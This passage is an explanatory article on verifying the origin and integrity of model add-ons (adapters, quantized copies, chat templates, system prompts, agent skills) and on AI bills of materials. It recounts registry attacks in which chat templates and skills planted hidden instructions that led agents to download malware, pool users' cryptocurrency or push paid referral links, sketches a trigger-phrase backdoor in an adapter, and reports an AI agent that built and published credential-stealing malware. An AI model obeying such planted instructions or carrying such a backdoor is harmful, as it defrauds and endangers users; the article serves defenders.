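# Checking the origin and integrity of adapters, model converters and behavior profiles

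## What these modules are and what a check can establish

A large language model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies that use one usually start from a base model, which a laboratory has trained and published, and add modules to it. These modules can be small files of extra weights, copies of the model that a tool has rewritten in another format, or pages of instructions that load with the model. Every module changes what the finished system does, and each may come from a different person. Anyone deciding whether to accept a module has much the same worry as a programmer using a library from the internet. Programmers have had decades to build tools for that problem, but only some of them work for AI modules, mostly because nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer reads source code.

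### Adapters, converters and profiles

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that an operator loads on top of a base model. For example, a law firm that wants a general model to draft in its house style could train the whole model further, but it would then have to store a full-size copy for each task. With adapters, it can store one base model and a small file of changes for each task.

Most adapters come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base model frozen and learning a compact correction to it. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that the adapter targets, the adapted model uses

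W' = W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small, and the saving comes from there: W holds d × k numbers, while B and A together hold r × (d + k). Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16. The adapter holds 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers and the original matrix 16,777,216, so the adapter is about 0.8% of its size. For GPT-3, at rank 4 and with only some of the matrices adapted, Hu and colleagues ended up with a 35 MB file to go with a 350 GB model.

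A small adapter can change a model substantially. The product BA has the full 4,096 by 4,096 shape, so adding it can shift every one of the 16.8 million entries in W. On GLUE, a standard set of language tests, Hu and colleagues found that a model with a LoRA adapter of 0.8 million numbers averaged 89.0, while the same model with all 355 million weights retrained averaged 88.9. If an adapter can teach a model nearly anything that retraining can, it can presumably teach it harmful behavior too.

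Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, took a census of public adapters for seven popular base models on November 24, 2026. The median rank among 7,051 LoRA adapters was 16, and the median file for base models with 8 billion weights was 160 MiB. This matches the calculated size of a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B that covers the seven main matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which holds about 41.9 million numbers at four bytes each. A reviewer can therefore predict an adapter's size from its stated rank and targets, and question a file that differs. A matching size is only weak evidence that the file is what it claims to be, because the test is very easy to pass.

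LoRA multiplies BA by a constant that common tools keep in a settings file beside the weights, so someone can make the adapter stronger or weaker by editing that file, without changing any weights. An operator can run the adapter beside the base model or merge it by computing W' once and storing the result. After a merge, there is no separate adapter file to inspect, and the weights no longer match what the base model's publisher released.

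A converter is a tool or service that rewrites a model in another file format or at lower numerical precision. Its most common use is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model of 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4 GB at 4 bits, so it can run on a laptop instead of a server. Because quantization rounds the weights, the copy gives slightly different answers.

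Adapters are often run on converted models. *Fine-Tuning Gemma 4 Edge Models for MATLAB Signal-Processing Code* (2026) describes three rank-16 adapters trained on 66 examples for two small Google models. One adapter was trained against 16-bit weights and two against 4-bit weights, but inference used the official 8-bit exports. The adapters therefore ran on weights somewhat different from the ones they had learned to correct, though not because of any tampering. With its adapter, the larger model's answers shrank from 1,713 tokens (word pieces) to 1,283 on average. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) are stricter than common practice about matching adapters to base models. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, they write that an adapter needs the exact base model used in its training and that no package manager enforces the pairing.

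A profile is text and settings that load with a model. The simplest example is a system prompt, which gives instructions at the top of every conversation, such as to answer in French or never quote a price. A chat template is a small program, shipped with the model, that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. An agent skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads to do a task, such as filing an expense claim.

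Cesarano and Monperrus make a useful distinction between symbolic and trained artifacts. Templates, prompts and scripts are symbolic, meaning a person can work out their behavior by reading them. Adapters and quantized copies are trained, and inspection alone does not reveal what they will do. The distinction seems right for chat templates, but it overstates how much a person can learn by reading a system prompt, because the prompt's effect depends on the model it is given to.

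### Files that run code

Some modules can harm the computer that loads them as well as distort the model's answers. Certain file formats, such as Python's older "pickle" format, can contain code that runs when someone loads the file. Others, such as safetensors, store only numbers and labels. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public registry for models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Such an attack requires no special training of the model, which may still answer normally.

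An adapter in a numbers-only format such as safetensors cannot run code on the machine that stores it, so it cannot steal a password from that machine, but it can still make the model give customers false information. Skills carry both risks because their instructions steer the model and their scripts run as ordinary programs.

### The scale of sharing

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's summer report. According to the same article, 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In September 2026, client software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories,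 according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), an article on the autumn edition of Hugging Face's report.

Many of these models are derived from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were finetunes (versions trained further) and thirteen were quantized copies. A parent's model card, the page that describes it, was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of the derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated."

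A copy is often more popular than the original. On the October listing, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 showed 117,000 downloads, while a quantized version from another account, ISTA-DASLab, showed 1.38 million. People then build on the copies. Constellation Research, quoting the summer report, names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Identifying quantized models also takes some guesswork. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched model names and tags for telltale words because Hugging Face had no single flag for quantization at the time.

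The software that runs adapters does little to screen out bad ones. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems that serve many adapters on one base model and found none that addressed whether to admit untrusted adapters, so that decision falls to the operator.

### A support assistant

Imagine an online shop that runs a customer-support assistant. It has six parts, and the shop wrote only one of them.

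| Part | Where it came from | What it is | What a reader can learn from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A well-known laboratory, which signed it | 8 billion weights | Size and structure |
| Adapter | A contractor, who trained it on old support tickets | A rank-16 LoRA file | Rank, targets and settings |
| Quantized copy | An outside account on a public registry | The same base model at 4 bits | Size, structure and precision |
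| Chat template | The same outside account, inside the quantized file | A short program | Everything it does to the text |
| System prompt | The shop's support team | A page of instructions | Every word |
| Agent skill | A public registry of skills | Instructions and a script that looks up orders | Every word and every line of code |

In this common arrangement, the laboratory signed its own files, but the shop runs the 4-bit copy to save money. Quantization changes the weights, so the laboratory's signature does not match the copy. Verifying the signature on the original files therefore establishes nothing about the copy the shop uses to answer its customers.

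### The vocabulary of checking

A digest is a short number that a program computes from a file. If a single byte of the file changes, the digest changes, and for the digests in common use nobody has published a way to make two different files share one. Comparing digests therefore shows whether two files are identical. This helps only if the reference digest comes from a trustworthy source, because someone who has broken into a download page can replace both the file and the digest.

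A signature deals with that weakness. The publisher approves a digest with a secret key, or with a verified identity such as a company account, and anyone can then confirm that approval. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that publishers of open models should sign them with Sigstore, a public signing system that software projects already use. The risks they list include an attacker replacing a model with malware and someone poisoning a model's training data. A signature on the weights lets users detect the replacement but not the poisoning, because the publisher would sign the poisoned model without knowing about the poisoning.

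Provenance is the record of where a module came from and how it was made, including the base model, the data, the training script and whose machines were used. Anyone can publish such a record on a web page. An attestation is a statement signed by its issuer, so others can verify who made it. A build service might attest that it produced a file from a particular script, and a server might attest to the software it has loaded. Readers still have to decide whether to trust the issuer.

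A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The contractor's adapter might answer ten thousand customers politely but approve a refund for anyone whose message contains one odd phrase. The shop's testers would have no reason to type that phrase, so they would see a polite and accurate assistant. Someone other than the contractor could have planted the backdoor by slipping examples into the old tickets.

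### Four questions

The question of whether a module is safe can be divided into four narrower ones. Are its bytes the published ones? Who made it, and how? What does it do? Is it the module that is running now? People often confuse these questions, but a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

Matching a digest from a reliable source makes it almost certain that a team holds the published bytes, but it doesn't show how those bytes were produced. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) describes a small lab's review of its own releases. The lab had no record of the training data for one adapter, from June, and no notebook from the training run for another. The researchers had to reconstruct the history from surviving notebooks, upload times and the adapter files themselves. A user who verified every byte of those adapters would still know no more than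 the lab does about what went into them.

A signature is good evidence of who made a module, but it is harder to establish how they made it. In ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare digests. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for training because variations in how graphics chips schedule their work, along with small rounding differences, add up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure end with different weights. File conversion usually produces identical output each time, which makes converters easier to check than adapters. Even a genuine maker can release a bad file. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build process of LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and published a release that stole cloud credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this as a case in which the legitimate build system produced the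 malicious release, so its signatures would be valid.

Only testing shows what a module does, and a test can be too easy. The Tajik lab had judged its 2025 models by reading their answers. Every model produced Tajik letters and words, so the weak adapters looked as good as the strongest model. Good results can also become outdated. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a measurement of GPT-4, which OpenAI served over the internet. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could not select the earlier version, so by the third month even a careful, correct evaluation from the first would no longer have described the model they were using.

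An operator who hosts the model has more control, but the model that customers use can still change after a check. According to Kliukovkin, the documentation of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, describes commands that load and unload adapters while the server runs. The shop's assistant could therefore pass every check and have a different adapter a few hours later. Routing rules can also send customers to another version of the model, even if the file the team tested has not changed.

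Even if the shop solves all this and can show that the approved file is the one running, the file may still be a poor one. In October 2025 the Tajik lab quantized one of its models to 4 bits and, with no attacker involved, uploaded the result without layers, the stacked blocks of weights a model computes with. An operator who loaded that copy could have proved that the server held exactly what the lab had published. Some other quantized copies in public registries do not work either, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) describes how to catch them.

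## Deciding what to guard against: documented attacks on registries

The Tajik lab broke its own upload by accident, but other people have deliberately put harmful modules on public registries. The published cases are an operator's best guide to which dangers are already common. Most of these attacks had little to do with language models and used a model or skill to deliver ordinary malware, meant to steal passwords, cryptocurrency or computing time.

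### The false Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within about two weeks, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a malicious imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the account behind it copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to the real documentation, but added an instruction to run a program from the repository. On Windows, that program silently downloaded another, which collected saved browser passwords, login cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the first program failed without an error message.

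The program in the Hugging Face repository looked up its instructions on an outside site each time it ran. The password stealer was never in the repository, so the attackers could change the malware without changing any file hosted there.

HiddenLayer, a security company, found the repository on May 7. By then it was first on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated those numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked machine-made, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical program in six repositories that another account had uploaded on April 24. It told anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine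 and change every password stored on it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and can install skills written by strangers. In ClawHub's early weeks, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

At the start of February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, about 12%. It attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking documentation that told users to first install another program, which stole credentials. The attackers chose subjects that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 skills whose names were variations on ClawHub's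 own. The other six malicious skills worked differently. Two offered what looked like a working search of betting markets, but the search also gave an outsider control of the computer. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

Bitdefender and the Chinese response team Antiy CERT also produced counts. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's figure, and VPNCentral cites Antiy CERT's.

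| Who counted | When | Malicious skills | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Early February 2026 | About 17% | The skills it analyzed from the first few weeks |
| Antiy CERT, cited by VPNCentral | February 5, 2026 | 1,184, from 12 accounts | Total not stated |
| Koi | February 16, 2026 | 824 | More than 10,700 |

Growth of the registry cannot explain all of the difference between the counts, because Antiy's is higher than the one Koi made eleven days later. The companies must have applied different tests or looked at different sets of skills. One account was responsible for 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills Antiy counted, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the share of the registry it represented fell below 8%.

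ClawHub responded by screening skills with its own scanner and with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Unit 42 then studied the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Three delivered password stealers for Macs. JFrog, another security company, had disclosed one of these three skills in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. A fourth skill, letssendit, had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so that the operator could buy a new token before they did. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them. Unit 42 does not report how many skills it examined, so its findings cannot be used to calculate the rate of malicious skills.

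### Models that run code when they load

Some model files can run an attacker's code when they are simply opened, whereas the ClawHavoc victims had to follow an instruction. In May 2025, two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, contained a model file that ran hidden code and collected information about the computer. According to JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025), the publisher's name imitated Alibaba's cloud service. In March 2026, a Hugging Face repository appeared to offer a model from Qwen2, part of Alibaba's family of open models. Its only file, 10.2 KB in the pickle format, was far too small to be a language model and gave an attacker remote control of the machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 108 downloads in three days. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged the repository, and Hugging Face removed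 it after the report.

A larger campaign with fake Qwen2 models began in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on research by Pluto Security, reports 31 repositories under seven accounts and more than 32,000 downloads. The most popular repository contained no model. Users who loaded it with the option that lets a repository supply its own Python code started a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also opened remote access. Hugging Face and the Chinese registry ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

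Whether an operator agrees to run a repository's code matters more than the format of the weights. Insisting on safetensors gains little if the operator also runs the Python files stored beside the weights. Software flaws can also let such code run without the operator's agreement. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in the Diffusers library that would let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. No attacks using these flaws were reported.

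ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a summary of JFrog's research, describes an AI agent that published a fake Llama model on November 24, 2026, to steal credentials from servers. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run sent its operator's keys to a public repository. Five hours later the same account published a second fake model, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

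### Safe modes and "Safe" labels

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined how well five frameworks (the software libraries people use to build and run models) and five registries protect someone who loads a stranger's model. Every framework had at least one documented way of saving a model that allows the file to run any code when it loads. Two tools, Keras and Skops, offered a protected way to load complete models, but the study found three new flaws in each that let a file run code. The maintainers have since fixed all six, but Google's security team wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," and told the researchers not to rely on Keras's "safe mode" to prevent this.

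Among the registries, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. With its permission, the researchers uploaded their six exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe," and the scan of the sixth never finished. The two files labeled "Safe" were in a format that none of the scanners supported, so "not checked" would have been more accurate. Two harmless models that contained custom code also received the "Unsafe" label.

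The labels affect how comfortable people feel loading a shared model. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 practitioners to rate that comfort from 1 to 10. The average rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when the code had safe mode switched on, and the number who worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and came from social media and personal contacts, but the effect is large. Pluto's campaign suggests that this comfort was still premature a year later, since Hugging Face's scanners passed the most popular fake Qwen2 repository.

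### Planted changes in behavior

The danger specific to AI is that a module can change what a model tells people or what an agent does. Attackers have done this in the wild with chat templates and skills.

GGUF is a file format that people often use to run quantized models on their own computers, and each file carries a chat template. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, and in all five the chat template added text to the conversation that the user never saw.

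One account, Mir2k, published two models with a Windows trojan hidden in the files. The trojan was inert, and the templates were clean at first. Days later the account replaced the templates, and the models then began every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model. When a message contained a certain common phrase, the template inserted a false instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. This backdoor was in the template, which is a program that a person can read.

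A day after Düzgün's report, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face had disabled all five models. A copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another public model library.

These two campaigns changed the agent's behavior to deliver malware, but in money-radar, the last of Unit 42's five skills, the behavior itself was the harm. The skill offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside site before answering any financial question, and always give the referral links on that list. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. No passwords were stolen this way, but users received paid advertising that looked like advice.

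There appears to be no public report of an attacker planting hidden behavior in the weights of an adapter or model that other people then downloaded, but this is weak reassurance. Düzgün could look for bad templates because templates are short programs, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 of them. Nobody can read three million sets of weights, so an attack through weights could go unnoticed for much longer than an attack through templates.

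Still, the online shop can use the record of attacks to decide what to check first. Its chat template and skill came from the kinds of places where attackers are already active, so it should read those before it checks the contractor's adapter.

### How far to trust the counts

Although the title of Düzgün's report refers to "2400+ Victims," Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One user can download a file many times, and many of those who downloaded Mir2k's models may never have run the command. The count also kept rising after the report came out, from Düzgün's figure of 2,428 on November 27 to 2,807 in a check the next day that Faisal cites.

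The privacy-filter figure is worse. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported 244,000 downloads as malware on "more than 240,000 computers," although HiddenLayer, the source of the download count, believed the attackers had faked much of it. No outsider knows how many people ran the program.

Pluto Security had firmer evidence that at least some people ran the code. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and it saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later. The main fake Qwen2 repository showed 28,412 downloads by October 28, but the wallet total suggests far fewer lasting infections.

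Counts of malicious models vary even more. Digregorio and colleagues cite one project that found 91 on Hugging Face in three months. They also cite the scanning company Protect AI, which had flagged "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Düzgün's scan, which looked for particular tricks in templates and GGUF files, found five. Protect AI's flags include many harmless files, and some of the other flagged models are probably not attacks either. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many flagged models on Hugging Face came from a South Korean research network and may have been the work of security researchers.

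### The cases by method and harm

| Case | What the attackers exploited | Harm sought | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | A copied name and a program that users ran | Stolen passwords and wallets | Hugging Face removed it |
| ClawHavoc skills | Installation instructions, and some copied names | Stolen credentials | ClawHub removed or marked them and added scanning |
| letssendit skill | Instructions an agent obeyed | Pooled cryptocurrency | OpenClaw deleted it |
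| money-radar skill | Instructions an agent obeyed | Financial advice bent toward referral fees | OpenClaw deleted it |
| Fake Qwen2 models, autumn 2026 | A copied name and code that ran on loading | Cryptocurrency mining, some remote access | Registries removed accounts, and more repositories appeared |
| Fake Llama model | A copied name and code that ran on loading | Stolen server credentials | Hugging Face disabled it the same day |
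| Mir2k models | A chat template and a hidden program | Stolen passwords, remote control, mining | Hugging Face disabled them |
| timdedid models | A template's instructions to an agent | Unknown, as nobody recovered the script | Hugging Face disabled them |

Most of the confirmed cases in the table are ClawHavoc skills, which stole credentials. Those skills could access anything the agent could, which on many machines includes email and company accounts.

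None of these reports describes a stolen publisher account. The attackers mostly seem to have opened their own accounts, which takes less effort. Account theft is still a danger, as the malicious LiteLLM release showed for ordinary software, and registries are targets too. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed that a cyberattack powered by an AI agent had hit the company (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*).

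### What each of the four questions would have caught

Checking that a file matches the published one would have stopped almost none of these attacks, because the victims received exactly what the attackers had published. It would have helped someone who compared the fake Privacy Filter with a digest from OpenAI. It would also have helped a user who had approved one of Mir2k's models before November 26, since the later template would not have matched. It would not have caught the trojan, which was in the file from the start.

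Checking who made a module works well against copied names, since OpenAI had not published Open-OSS/privacy-filter and Alibaba had not published the fake Qwen2 models. It helps much less with a wallet tracker from an unknown developer, who may be correctly identified on the page and may have opened the account last week. An operator that admitted only publishers it already knew would probably have kept out every module in the table, along with most of what is on a public registry.

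A careful reviewer would have caught most of these cases by checking what the module does. The extra instruction in the false Privacy Filter, the installation steps in a ClawHavoc skill and the text in a timdedid template each gave good reason to refuse the module. The review has to happen before loading, because opening a fake Qwen2 model to test it is enough to start the miner. It also has to be done by a person, or at least involve more than a scanner's verdict, because scanners passed many of these modules.

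Checking the last question, whether the approved module is the one running now, would have caught Mir2k's switch on any server that automatically fetched the newest version. It would have missed money-radar, because that skill took its recommendations from an outside site. Its files would still have matched the approved copy when the publisher changed the recommendations.

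## Listing every module: bills of materials for AI systems

An operator can notice a switched chat template, as in the Mir2k case, only if it has a record of the template it approved. For ordinary software, many companies keep this kind of record as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components, usually with the supplier, version and license of each. Most programs contain many libraries that other people wrote. When researchers find a flaw in one of them, a company with good SBOMs can search its lists instead of asking every team what it uses.

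An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) for the online shop's assistant would list the program that serves the model, the Python libraries it uses and perhaps the skill's script. It would omit the adapter, the 4-bit copy and the system prompt, which determine most of what customers read. An SBOM for AI, or AIBOM, adds entries for models and datasets and records which model each derived model came from.

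### The G7 minimum elements

On May 12, 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It creates no legal duties, and the group expects to revise it. Its 50 elements add to those in an ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), because an AI system is also software.

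The elements fall into seven clusters. One describes the list itself, including its author, its date and the author's signature. The others cover the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures and its performance indicators. The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements, including a name, a producer, a version, a license and a hash value (the group's term for a digest).

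The group does not mention adapters, quantized copies, chat templates, system prompts or skills by name, so whoever writes the list has to decide where each belongs.

| Module | Closest G7 elements | What has no clear place |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The models cluster, with the base model under "lineage" in the model description | Whether the operator merges it into the base model or runs it alongside |
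| Quantized copy | The models cluster, with its own hash and a "largely derived from" link to the original | The converter that made it |
| Chat template | Input preprocessing, under the model's input-output properties | The template's text |
| System prompt | At a stretch, "other software tools and components" | Nearly everything about it |
| Agent skill | System components, or tools under infrastructure software | The written instructions |

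Adapters fit a bill of materials best, because the group's notes on lineage mention fine-tuning and its notes on producers allow for several companies that each did part of the training. The system prompt fits worst, since an author could list it only at a stretch, under "other software tools and components." That heading is so broad that two companies would probably record their prompts differently, and a program comparing their lists would miss the match.

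The gap for skills matters more because the instructions themselves can be harmful, as in the money-radar skill, which steered users toward referral links. The group's "system data flow" element helps here, since it suggests listing the outside services that a system contacts. An accurate list for an assistant with money-radar installed would have included the site that supplied the skill's recommendations, and a reviewer could have asked who controlled that site.

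The group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may handle the question differently.

### Recording a model's parent

The G7 group does not prescribe a file format. The two in wide use are CycloneDX, run by the software security nonprofit OWASP, and SPDX, run by the Linux Foundation. Both can record that one model came from another, but they do it differently.

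In CycloneDX, every model is a component, and a component can have a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) recommends a pedigree for fine-tuned models, quantized copies, format conversions and adapters. Each ancestor is also a component and may have its own pedigree, so a reader can trace a 4-bit copy back to the laboratory that trained the original. A publisher can also record the descendants it knows about.

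The guide's example is a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that Unsloth prepared for its own training tools. The entry for the parent model gives Meta's name and the model's name but no revision, so if Meta had changed the files in that repository, nobody could tell from the list which files Unsloth had started from. CycloneDX allows much more precise entries. Another example in the guide identifies a quantized Qwen3 model by its file name and its commit, the code that marks one saved state of a repository. A list meant for security should identify parent models that way too.

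The OWASP CycloneDX guide advises treating chat templates as components, but its example for a Qwen model records only that the template is "ChatML," the name of a common layout. A publisher could replace the template's contents without changing that name. The guide has no section on system prompts or agent skills, although a team can list either one as an ordinary file.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an open working group extended SPDX to AI. More than 90 participants considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36, which appeared in SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. SPDX links two entries with a separate statement called a relationship. One relationship is "contains", and another is "descendant of", which can link a quantized copy to its original. Because the statement is separate from both entries, a third party can add one without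 editing what the publisher wrote.

Version 3.0 has little for the modules in the shop's assistant beyond that general link. The working group was adding fields for fine-tuning history, prompts and agents to version 3.1 when Rajbahadur and colleagues wrote their paper. CycloneDX currently has clearer instructions for listing an adapter.

### The support assistant's list

Here is the shop's list, shortened to five facts about each part. The digests are made up and much shorter than real ones, which usually have 64 characters.

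| Part | Digest | Supplier | Version | Parent | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7c1e… | The laboratory | 1.0 | None | Apache 2.0 |
| Adapter | a94f… | The contractor | 3 | Base model, 7c1e… | Owned by the shop |
| Quantized copy | 20bd… | An outside account | Commit 5e8d… | Base model, revision unknown | None stated |
| Chat template | e6c3… | The same account | Commit 5e8d… | Unknown | None stated |
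| System prompt | 58fa… | The support team | 14 | Version 13 | Owned by the shop |
| Agent skill | 0b72… | A registry publisher | 1.2.0 | None | MIT |

Filling in the table reveals several facts the shop may not have known. The base model is not on the shop's server and is listed only because two other parts derive from it. The adapter's parent is the original model, but the server loads the adapter onto the 4-bit copy, a pairing the contractor may never have tested. The copy has no stated license, and nobody knows which revision of the original it came from. The shop could fix both problems by quantizing the laboratory's signed files itself.

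The template has its own row because the digest of the quantized file that contains it changes with any edit to the file. If the outside account uploads an improved copy next month, only the template's own digest will show whether someone also rewrote the template.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks authors to write "unknown" for a model's hash when they have no access to the file, which is usually the case for customers of a hosted model. A fuller list would also have a row for the old support tickets, because the G7 dataset elements include where data came from and whether it contains personal information. Only the contractor can supply details of how it selected and prepared the tickets.

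### How complete automatic lists are

Few operators will write these lists by hand for every model they try, so the quality of automatically generated lists matters. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator reads a model's public page and files, writes a CycloneDX list and scores it out of 100 for how many expected fields it contains. The average score was 54.3, with a range of 46.6 to 68.7.

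Even those scores are generous, because 20 of the 100 points are for required fields, such as the name of the list's format, which the generator filled in every time. Fields that depend on the publisher were filled in much less often. A license appeared in 73.1% of the lists, training datasets in 39.4%, known limitations in 16.7% and an assessment of safety risks in 9.8%. Almost every list had a description, but only 211 lists (0.2%) had one that was more than a placeholder.

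Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. None of the 97,940 lists had an entry for intended use or evaluation metrics, although many model cards on Hugging Face discuss both. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. The study therefore measures what an operator gets from this tool today, and publishers may have disclosed somewhat more than the scores suggest.

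The bigger problem for an operator worried about tampering is that the fields in the study include neither a digest of the model's files nor its parent. The 269 lists with the top score mostly described well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were for GGUF copies, the kind of file that Mir2k used to deliver a trojan. The account behind the false Privacy Filter had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, so a generator that reads descriptions might well have scored the fake about as highly as the real one. Erfan and colleagues warn developers not to assume that a list is complete because it exists, and even a complete list is not evidence that the model is harmless.

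### What practitioners wanted and what they had

The SPDX team's research helps explain why so many fields are empty. Between 2022 and mid-2023, Rajbahadur and colleagues recruited ten practitioners from outside their working group, in industries that included healthcare software, logistics and entertainment. The researchers did not show them the proposed fields, so that the answers would reflect what the practitioners needed. The main complaint was that organizations traced the origins of their AI systems in an ad hoc way, if at all. An executive at a healthcare software company called traceability "a general mystery across the industry." A machine learning engineer at a startup said the company usually put off documentation, so the engineer spent a lot of time explaining things in person.

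A lead data scientist listed what to look for in someone else's model: the license, available support, training data, known biases, reported accuracy and how the publisher tested it. SPDX 3.0 can record nearly everything the ten people asked for, except a system's configuration and deployment. The working group postponed those to version 3.1 because they were hard to capture. This gap is unfortunate for the shop, since a system prompt and the choice of which adapter to load are arguably both configuration.

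From June to September 2024, a team at a large multinational software company tried the SPDX fields on its own work. The fields covered every item on the company's existing checklists, one for its ethics policy and one for legal review. The team found it could extract 60% of the fields in existing model cards from an SPDX list. For models from other companies, it could fill 40% of the fields automatically from registries and websites.

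The first result shows only that a field exists for each covered item, and someone still has to know what to enter. The 40% figure is more useful to the shop, which gets five of its six parts from outsiders, because it suggests that most of the list for an outside model will need manual research or stay blank.

In early drafts of the standard, the working group tried to record everything, but practitioners resisted because most organizations do not keep such detailed records. The group then made only five fields mandatory for models and six for datasets. As a result, a valid list is easy to produce but may contain very little.

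### Lists that their authors get wrong

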